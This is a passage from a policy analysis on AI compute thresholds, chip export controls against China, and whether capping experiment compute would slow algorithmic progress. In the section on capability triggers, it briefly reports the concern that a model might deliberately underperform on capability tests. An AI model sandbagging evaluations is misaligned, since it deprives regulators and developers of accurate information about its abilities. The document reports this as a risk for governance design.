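Hooker concludes from such gaps that thresholds in their current form will probably fail to reduce risk. When she wrote the essay, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's policy primer, draws on her work. She objects that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers can predict how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as compute grows, but they are much worse at predicting when a specific ability, such as helping with a cyberattack, will appear. A threshold chosen years in advance is therefore largely a guess.

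She also presents evidence that the link between size and performance is weakening. On a public leaderboard, the best small models, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), improved from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. This weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it might seem, because a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a larger one trained on little.

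Her examples of poorly defined rules are stronger. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but each link is loose. They reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. In their view, it should only identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations should then determine what safeguards the developer needs. They compare the threshold to US pollution rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment. For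 this first step, compute has practical advantages over capability tests. A developer knows the figure before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the code, and a developer with given algorithms cannot reduce it without making the model worse.

Using compute thresholds as a first step before evaluation is a good answer to the objection that they catch too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some paperwork and an evaluation, and in the EU can then ask for an exemption. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the line never gets the evaluation that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler expect compute to lose its value as a proxy gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They recommend reviewing the threshold every couple of months, and more often if efficiency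 improves faster. Both this timetable and the expectation of gradual change are hard to reconcile with a sudden rise in g.

Another criticism, made in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, is that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. The effect is probably small because developers already have a strong financial incentive to do so. Cutting the compute for a $70 million training run tenfold saves $63 million.

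### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

Some defenders of compute thresholds think the threshold should rise as the largest models use more compute. New dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends using compute to find those models and focusing on them. The EU Act is similar in that it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day.

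The argument works best when software spreads quickly. If every developer has equally efficient software, the one with the most physical compute also has the most effective compute. This need not hold when a developer keeps a breakthrough to itself. Suppose the largest model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that. A rival whose software is twelve times as efficient could match the model with 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and remain below the threshold. The moving threshold would then miss the kind of leader that software-led acceleration might produce.

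A moving threshold fails when a fixed level of capability is dangerous, even with shared software. In the next example, the largest training run grows fivefold a year, g is 3, and the dangerous capability starts exactly at the threshold.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
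| Compute the dangerous capability needs | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| How far the requirement is below the line | At the line | 15-fold | 225-fold |

If the threshold had stayed at 10²⁶, the gap after two years would be 9-fold. If compute stopped growing but software kept improving at the same pace, the moving threshold would stop too, and the gap would again grow threefold a year.

Governing the frontier can still be enough if society learns to handle each danger before it spreads. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how responsible work at the frontier could give others time to develop safety practices and defences. The erosion formula gives the length of this period if T′ is the compute that smaller groups can afford. Two years may be enough to find and repair many of the software flaws a new model can exploit. It is probably too short to prepare for every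 pathogen a model could help someone make, and seven months is certainly too short.

California's law has the same tension. It applies to models at the frontier, but it defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm, either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature concedes in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose such a risk and that it may then need to pass another law.

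### What each repair would need

| Trigger | What it needs to work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower line, or one indexed to software progress | An agreed value of g, frequent updates, staff to oversee smaller developers | Gains from inference; a jump in g between updates |
| Relative line, such as the top tenth of models | A register that includes small and unreleased models | Dangerous capabilities that have spread below the line |
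| Company revenue | Audited accounts | Rich start-ups with few sales; small groups |
| Research spending | A common definition of AI research costs, including compute | Small groups with cheap methods or stolen weights |
| Capability | Reliable tests and access to the model | Models that nobody tests; abilities that a test fails to reveal |

Lowering a threshold may add fewer models than expected. In the forecast for 2028, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers only about twice as many models as one of 10²⁶. Indexing the threshold to algorithmic progress is harder, because officials would have to agree on g, the yearly rate of progress. Over two years, the lowest estimate, 1.57-fold a year, would lower the threshold 2.5-fold, while sixtyfold progress a year would lower it 3,600-fold. Officials could instead tie the threshold to regular measurements of the compute that leading developers need to match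 a fixed older model. A threshold in effective compute would serve the same purpose, but Heim and Koessler advise against it for now, partly because checking a company's figure could expose its methods.

Hooker prefers a relative threshold. She would rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5 to 10%, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would keep the number of examined models manageable. However, a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be examined, and a ranking of released models would leave out models that companies use only internally.

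Revenue is currently a second condition alongside the compute threshold, so it narrows the group of developers with heavier duties. Requiring either condition instead of both would deal better with software progress, because a company with large revenues would have duties even when its models, including small student models, stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Research spending would be a better trigger than revenue for software-led acceleration, since a company that automates its research still has to pay for experiments and for the chips that run its AI researchers, even if it never trains an unusually large model. Final training runs can be a small part of research spending, so a spending trigger would cover much that a training threshold misses.

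A spending trigger would not cover a small group that obtains a dangerous capability cheaply. Only a capability trigger addresses that case directly, and it is the hardest to apply. Heim and Koessler note that it is hard to prove a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a question can alter the result, and that a company might deliberately make its model underperform, or the model might do so itself. The tests also come too late to govern the start of training. Officials cannot test every model, so they still need a less expensive way to choose which ones to test.

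The most promising combination would place duties covering all models on every developer with high research spending, keep a compute threshold for other developers, and let a regulator designate any other model that tests show to be dangerous. The EU already has the power to designate models, but California's law has no equivalent. California's yearly review is also unlikely to suggest one, because under the law the Department of Technology is to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training. Compute and spending meet those criteria much better than capability does.

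## How well do chip export controls work against a rival that improves its software?

Compute thresholds place duties on developers at home, while export controls are the main chip policy aimed at developers abroad. Export controls act only on C, the physical compute in E = C × A. A rival that cannot buy enough chips can still raise A by improving its software. How much it can gain this way depends on how many chips it needs to find those improvements.

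### What the controls restrict in late 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, aims to limit both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them. The first rules, from October 2022, set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that in December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

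The United States then loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity that goes to US customers. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia also asked to sell the generation in between, Blackwell, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

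Few of the licensed chips reached China at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to use domestic processors, had restricted imports. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Part of China's chip shortage is therefore due to Beijing's own restrictions rather than US controls.

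Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a significant volume of compute to Chinese companies, and for most shipments to those four countries and Brazil. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, because BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity and had supported a bill to change this.

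Under the BIS rule, a "significant volume" of computing power starts at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny by frontier standards, but DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of similar speed, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. If better software cut the requirement threefold in a year, 250 chips would then be enough to do the same training in five months.

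The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share resources or workloads, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This works for final training runs because they need closely connected chips. But small experiments and copies of an AI researcher can run in separate buildings, so a company might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers and stay within the rule. BIS could argue that copies that build on each other's results share a workload, but it would have to know what they were doing.

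Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers worth at least $2.5 billion to China. No court has established these allegations, and the company is not a defendant, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026). One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

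The Justice and Commerce departments have also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, without announcing charges. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises their statement, which lists 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations. Prosecutions show that the government catches some smugglers, but not what share of the chips gets through. The alleged value in the Super Micro case alone roughly equals Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best-documented quarter.

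### Where a shortage of chips is felt first

A developer with too few chips has to decide which work to cut.

| Use of compute | Effect of a shortage | Hardware-led acceleration | Software-led acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | Smaller or slower runs | Binds first, because the largest runs keep growing | Binds later, because each run needs fewer operations |
| Experiments | Fewer ideas tested, and at smaller scale | Binds early, because large runs take the same chips | Binds first |
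| Running AI researchers | Fewer copies at work | Matters little while people do the research | Binds together with experiments once AI does the research |
| Serving customers | Rationing, lower revenue | Binds early as demand grows | The developer can cut it to free chips for research |

Serving customers is the most flexible use of a company's chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president of Tencent's cloud unit, as saying in 2025 that scarce graphics cards were its most severe problem and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States in adopting AI. Tencent is a large cloud provider, but a company that cared more about research than revenue could turn customers away. It could also publish its model weights so that other companies could run the model on their own chips.

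A chip shortage slows a rival's software research, and the effect grows once AI systems do that research. Suppose, for illustration, that the speed of software progress rises with the square root of experiment compute and, after automation, also with the fourth root of the number of AI copies doing research. If people do the research and the rival has a fifth of the leader's chips, the leader progresses 5^½, or about 2.2, times as fast. If AI systems do it, the rival also has a fifth as many researchers, and the leader progresses 5^½ × 5^¼, or about 3.3, times as fast. The exponents are guesses, but if the second is positive, the shortage slows the rival more after automation than before.

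A rival with less compute can fall further behind because its software also improves more slowly. If the leader's automated researchers raised software efficiency tenfold in a year, the rival's would raise it about twofold, and a fivefold deficit in effective compute would grow to 25-fold. This assumes that both start with equally good software and that the leader keeps its methods secret. A rival that obtained every new method immediately would remain only fivefold behind.

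Export controls also work slowly, because they reduce the flow of new chips but leave the rival with those it already has. Suppose the leader's stock grows 2.5-fold a year while the rival gets no new chips. After three months, roughly the time Forethought allows for one turn of the software loop, the leader's advantage in chips would have grown by only about a quarter. Controls on chipmaking equipment take even longer to have an effect. In a fast software-led episode, the starting ratio of chips matters most, so the US government would have to build up any advantage years beforehand.

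### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that overcame the controls with better software. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 describes training on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the restricted H100, but its links to other chips were less than half as fast.

DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links between chips by reserving part of each chip to manage the traffic and scheduling calculations to continue while data was in transit. They did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token.

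*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites DeepSeek's later reasoning model, R1, as evidence that fixed hardware limits do not reliably constrain what a developer can build. The example shows that clever engineering can make up for slow links between chips, but it is weaker evidence about scarce compute, because the H800 lost almost no raw computing speed. BIS had set its original limits badly, and it restricted the H800 in October 2023.

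V3's headline cost of $5.6 million also leaves out most of what matters for research. The technical report assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour and states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival developer Anthropic, claims that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of high-end chips and that its efficiency gains were in line with the existing trend, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. Amodei has a commercial interest in the controls, but if he is right about the chips, even 20,000 of them could supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final training run would use less than 2% of that.

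DeepSeek's own staff have described limited compute as a constraint. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also reports his estimate that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much compute for the same results, and attributes this to the US restrictions. In December 2025, DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this with a larger pretraining run.

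DeepSeek greatly improved its software and still wanted more computing power. Nobody can observe how fast it would have improved with as many chips as OpenAI, which we would need to know to judge what the export controls achieved.

### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's best models trailed the American frontier by "several months or more". In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 on its index of general capability, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months. The open-weight models in that comparison include Meta's American ones, so it does not measure China's progress. A general index can also hide a larger or smaller gap in one skill,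 such as hacking.

None of these figures isolates the effect of export controls. Chan attributes the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories partly to limited capital, and Beijing's import restrictions have since worsened it. Distillation, by contrast, makes the gap look smaller.

A lag in months also becomes misleading when progress speeds up. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a rival seven months behind has about a fifth of the leader's effective compute. If both countries accelerated to 300-fold a year, the same fivefold gap would amount to a lag of less than three and a half months. An official who tracked only the lag in months might conclude that the controls had stopped working, even though the rival still had about a fifth of the leader's effective compute.

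### Do the controls aim at the wrong thing?

Gupta and Reddie think the mistake lies in the premise of compute limits, not just in where the limits are set. They call the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute behind it a mirage. At least two military projects could continue under any limit on data-centre chips. Ukraine's army uses small models with millions of parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orin boards, which are roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers have assembled a set of images for training a model to find the radar and missile components of American and allied destroyers.

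Gupta and Reddie also argue that Washington never defined the weapons use it wanted to prevent, so officials had no test to apply when commercial interests pushed for looser rules. The H200 decision fits this account. The administration negotiated over tariffs and volumes, and they see no sign that it tested the sale against credible misuse scenarios. They would define weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability, and use regularly updated tests to decide which systems to control.

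Supporters of the controls mostly worry about a different danger. The think tank IFP recommended in August 2026 that the US government tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to gain time and leverage for managing the risks of automated AI research. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that compute was likely to decide the competition, and that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, in large part because of the controls. Automated research strengthens their case because it turns a lead in compute into a lead in research labour. A country with five times the chips can run five times as many AI researchers of the same quality, as well as more experiments.

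Both arguments can be right, because a drone targeting system and a self-accelerating research programme need very different amounts of compute. Gupta and Reddie's military examples are good evidence that chip controls cannot prevent dangerous uses of AI in general, but they provide little evidence about whether a rival could match the leader's pace of automated research. Export controls also do nothing to slow an American leader. They might give the US government more time before a rival caught up, but that would help only if someone used the time.

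Comparing developers with similar staff but different numbers of chips, as AI takes over more of their work, could settle the dispute over how much software research depends on chips. The case for a lasting lead through chips would be strong if developers with fewer chips fell behind in proportion, and weak if they kept improving their software just as fast without copying from the leaders. Benchmark scores alone cannot separate better software from more compute or copying, so analysts would need the same evidence as a monitoring agency, including re-runs of training recipes and records of chip use.

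The H200s in Hong Kong could provide a test of whether having more chips speeds up software progress. They amount to almost 300 times the cluster that trained V3, and if Beijing let them in, some Chinese developers would probably receive far more than others. If those developers then pulled ahead of their domestic rivals in software efficiency as well as model size, chips would be the likely reason, unless they had also hired the best researchers.

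## Would limiting experiment compute slow the discovery of better algorithms?

Domestic rationing of experiment compute and export controls on chips could slow the discovery of better algorithms if researchers need a lot of compute to find them, but would achieve little if a few chips and hard thinking are enough. The evidence comes mainly from how much compute past discoveries used and from a few estimates of how well extra researchers can substitute for chips.

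### What past innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. For each one, he estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips where he could. The Transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips.

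Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Eight of those nine produce the same mathematical result more efficiently, so they can be checked without training a whole model. They can still need many chips for a short time. One method for splitting a training run across chips was developed on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, a little over 10²¹ FLOP, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

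His own table gives some reason to doubt this. The early innovations took little compute, but all eight from 2024 took more than GPT-2, and seven of them took at least 6 × 10²² FLOP. A cap at the level of GPT-2 would have permitted half of the innovations listed since 2014 but none of those from 2024. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the number of operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since computing speed per dollar rose about 1.3-fold a year.

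If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used for frontier models in 2025.

The result for eight H100s is weaker than the one for operations because Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and nine of the eleven that took the most operations are among the 13 without one. Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gain it measures to two, the Transformer and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against training data. A GPT-2-sized cap would have allowed the Transformer but not the Chinchilla experiments, which took about 10²³ FLOP.

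### What the published figures leave out

Because research papers describe the experiments that worked, Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts. They also leave out the earlier research that each innovation built on and most of the later work to check that it still helped in large models. He calls the figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. They may still overstate how much researchers needed, since a team under a compute cap would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

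Counting failed experiments would probably not be enough alone to overturn the result. Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10²¹ FLOP. If every innovation whose compute could be measured had taken ten times the published figure, 14 would still have taken less than 10²¹ FLOP.

The omission of closed laboratories and post-training is more serious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the largest experiments and publish few of them. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which the list excludes. Post-training used much less compute than pretraining for most of the period, so its experiments may also have needed less, but developers have since devoted far more compute to it.

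The count also shows only whether a single project would fit under a cap, and a large developer runs many projects at once. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion on research compute other than final training runs. At $2 per H100-hour, with the chips running at 40% of full speed, that would buy about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A tenfold cut would leave enough for about 800 projects the size of the most expensive one on Barnett's list. The cut would not have ruled out any innovation on the list, but OpenAI could have tested far fewer ideas. How much that matters depends on whether its researchers could have chosen better ideas to test.

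### A formula for labour and compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, which relates inputs to output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies a standard one to AI research:

Y = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour, human or AI, K is experiment compute, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The two weights of 0.5 are an assumption. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well labour and compute can replace each other.

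If ρ is below 0, labour and compute are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. Researchers, for example, need chips to test their ideas. With compute (K) fixed at 1, even an unlimited supply of researchers could not raise output (Y) above 32 if ρ is −0.2, or above about 6 if ρ is −0.4.

If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, so enough good researchers can keep raising the pace without more chips, for instance by designing better experiments or predicting which ones are not worth running. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The pace still has no ceiling, but with compute fixed, each doubling of labour raises it by only about 41%.

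Suppose a government cuts experiment compute tenfold, first while people do the research (L = 1) and then after AI systems have raised research labour a hundredfold (L = 100). The figures below are illustrative; they come only from the formula and do not estimate what a real cap would do.

| ρ | Labour (L) | Pace with full compute (K = 1) | Pace after the cut (K = 0.1) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
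| −0.2 (complements) | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| −0.2 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.04 | 5.7-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.2-fold |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2-fold |
| 0.3 (substitutes) | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 2.6-fold |
| 0.3 | 100 | 20.9 | 14.7 | 1.4-fold |

The result in the second row comes from raising 100 and 0.1 to the power −0.2, which gives 0.398 and 1.585. Their average is 0.9915, and 0.9915 to the power −5 is about 1.04.

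While people do the research, the cut slows progress roughly threefold at each value of ρ considered. Once automation has multiplied research labour by a hundred, ρ matters a great deal. With the cut in place, progress continues at about today's pace if ρ is −0.2, but is almost 15 times as fast if ρ is 0.3. Abundant AI labour therefore makes a compute cap more powerful in the first case and close to useless in the second, and testing the cap before automation would not show which case applies.

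The formula treats L and K as separate, although AI researchers need chips too. It also describes the pace at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

Some forecasters assume an answer to this question. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding researchers does not speed up progress in its model. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and convenient, but concedes that it rules out software-led acceleration.

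### What is known about ρ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the parameter ρ from AI companies' spending. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should respond by buying far more compute per researcher if the two are good substitutes, and the ratio should change less if they are complements. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

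The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. This estimate implies a ρ of about 0.61, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that, as the largest models grow, experiments need more compute to be informative about them. They replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of a frontier training run, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, experiments and labour are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve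 nothing unless the number of large experiments also grew.

With a hundred times more labour, the formula implies that a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress by 7% at the baseline estimate, but by a factor of ten if labour and compute are perfect complements.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite from You (2025) would put the ratio of research to training compute nearer nine to one, although the two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. The assumption is a particular problem for the version with large experiments, because it holds the number of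 those experiments constant and the analysis depends on changes in that number. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close fit is partly automatic. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they must. A small experiment may reveal little about a much larger model, but researchers can already predict some results from very small runs and might learn to predict more.

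In Barnett's figures, the compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year. Training compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year, so experiments were shrinking relative to the models they helped to improve. That counts against the idea that experiment compute must grow in proportion to training compute, at least for the initial research. Compute for later validation, which his figures mostly leave out, may well have grown as fast as training compute.

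### Why Davidson doubts a tight bottleneck

In other industries, economists usually find that labour and capital are complements, with ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate for US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that limited compute would soon halt software-led acceleration. Forethought's note disputes the comparison on several grounds.

In the factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labour by thousands. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but not of having workers who are cleverer or think faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

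Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, possibly because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. A factory might need decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

Davidson's best argument is that K is not really fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these grow in size as fast as frontier training runs. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did. This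 is a good reason to reject perfect complements, but it does not rule out a weaker bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, largely because he judges a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible. He formed these intuitions after asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, a situation nobody has seen. His range falls between the two estimates by Whitfill and Wu and outside the stated error margins of both, though those margins mean little with data from only four companies. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

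Compute caps can slow research substantially even when the compute bottleneck is too loose to prevent an explosion. In the table, with a hundred times more labour, a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by a factor of 3.2 to 5.7 across Davidson's range for ρ. Caps would be nearly useless only if ρ were clearly above 0, and the only direct evidence for that is the baseline estimate.

### An experiment that would settle it

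Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Because this is expensive with human researchers, they propose using AI agents instead. They also propose a still cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be quick, but it is unlikely to reveal ρ. By the formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress 1.40-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1.44-fold if ρ is 0.3, a difference too small for any manager to judge. A hundredfold increase in labour would speed up progress 6-fold and 21-fold respectively, but no manager has experience of an increase that large.

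An experiment with AI agents could cover the necessary range. A developer could set up four groups of teams to match the table, combining few or many agents with a full or one-tenth compute budget. Every team would try to improve the same training recipe. The developer would then measure each team's efficiency gain on a larger model that no team had been allowed to train. Labour and compute would be complements if the smaller budget reduced gains more for teams with many agents than for teams with few, and substitutes if it reduced them less.

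With 25 teams in each group and budgets of 10²³ and 10²² FLOP, the experiments would take about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or less than 6% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Running the agents and the final tests would take additional compute. The developer would also have to repeat the experiments with a larger target model to learn whether useful experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's analysis differ on this point.

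The results would have limits. Important discoveries are rare, so a few lucky teams could distort the averages. A trial of several weeks would show little about how teams might reorganise their research over a year. Today's agents may also waste compute in ways that better ones would not, which would make compute look more important than it will be later. Even so, a government would learn more from such a trial than from another analysis of old payrolls. The trial would have to take place inside a large developer, though, which may not want to publish the results.

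### Which kind of cap

A government could limit experiments by capping the computing operations a developer performs, the chips it owns, or the share of its compute it uses to make models more capable.

Barnett considers caps on operations and on chips. An operations cap might allow each developer or researcher up to 10²¹ FLOP a month, tracked by a cloud provider or by counters on the chips. A chip cap might allow hardware with a combined speed of up to five H100s, enforced through a central registry and location checks.

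A cap on chips and a cap on total operations would block different research. Many methods for spreading a training run across chips need hundreds of chips but almost no operations, so only a chip cap would stop them. For other research, a team could get around a chip cap by running fewer chips for longer. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ operations, and 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list took no more than that.

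Either cap is also easy to weaken if it applies to each organisation separately. Ten companies that stay under the limit and share their results can test ten times as many ideas as one. Such a rule limits the size of each experiment, but K in the formula is the total. Consumer hardware would also undermine very low chip caps, since a few dozen high-end gaming cards can do arithmetic about as fast as eight H100s. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports one proposal for a much larger version of this problem. If consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments could issue tradable permits for it or require chips unsuitable for training AI.

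A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would let a company keep using its chips to serve customers and do safety work. But someone would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, which is difficult when the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Small experiments are also hard to distinguish from other work on the same chips.

A limit set as a share of a company's compute also loosens as the company grows. Suppose a rule cuts the share used for experiments from 50% to 5%, while the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After two and a half years, its researchers would have about as much experiment compute as before the rule. An absolute limit on the computing operations used for research would avoid this.

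The growing stock of chips creates a further danger if the rule fails. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China, the two governments hold back software progress while data centres keep expanding. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this would leave a huge amount of compute available if the deal collapsed. Total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the piece quotes its estimate that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 or a day in 2040.

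The reader replies that some steps take a fixed amount of time however many chips are available. Training a new model alone currently takes months, so the one-day figure is hard to believe, but the direction of the effect seems right. That direction also does not depend on ρ, because chips released from other work could run both more experiments and more AI researchers, and when L and K grow by the same factor, so does Y.

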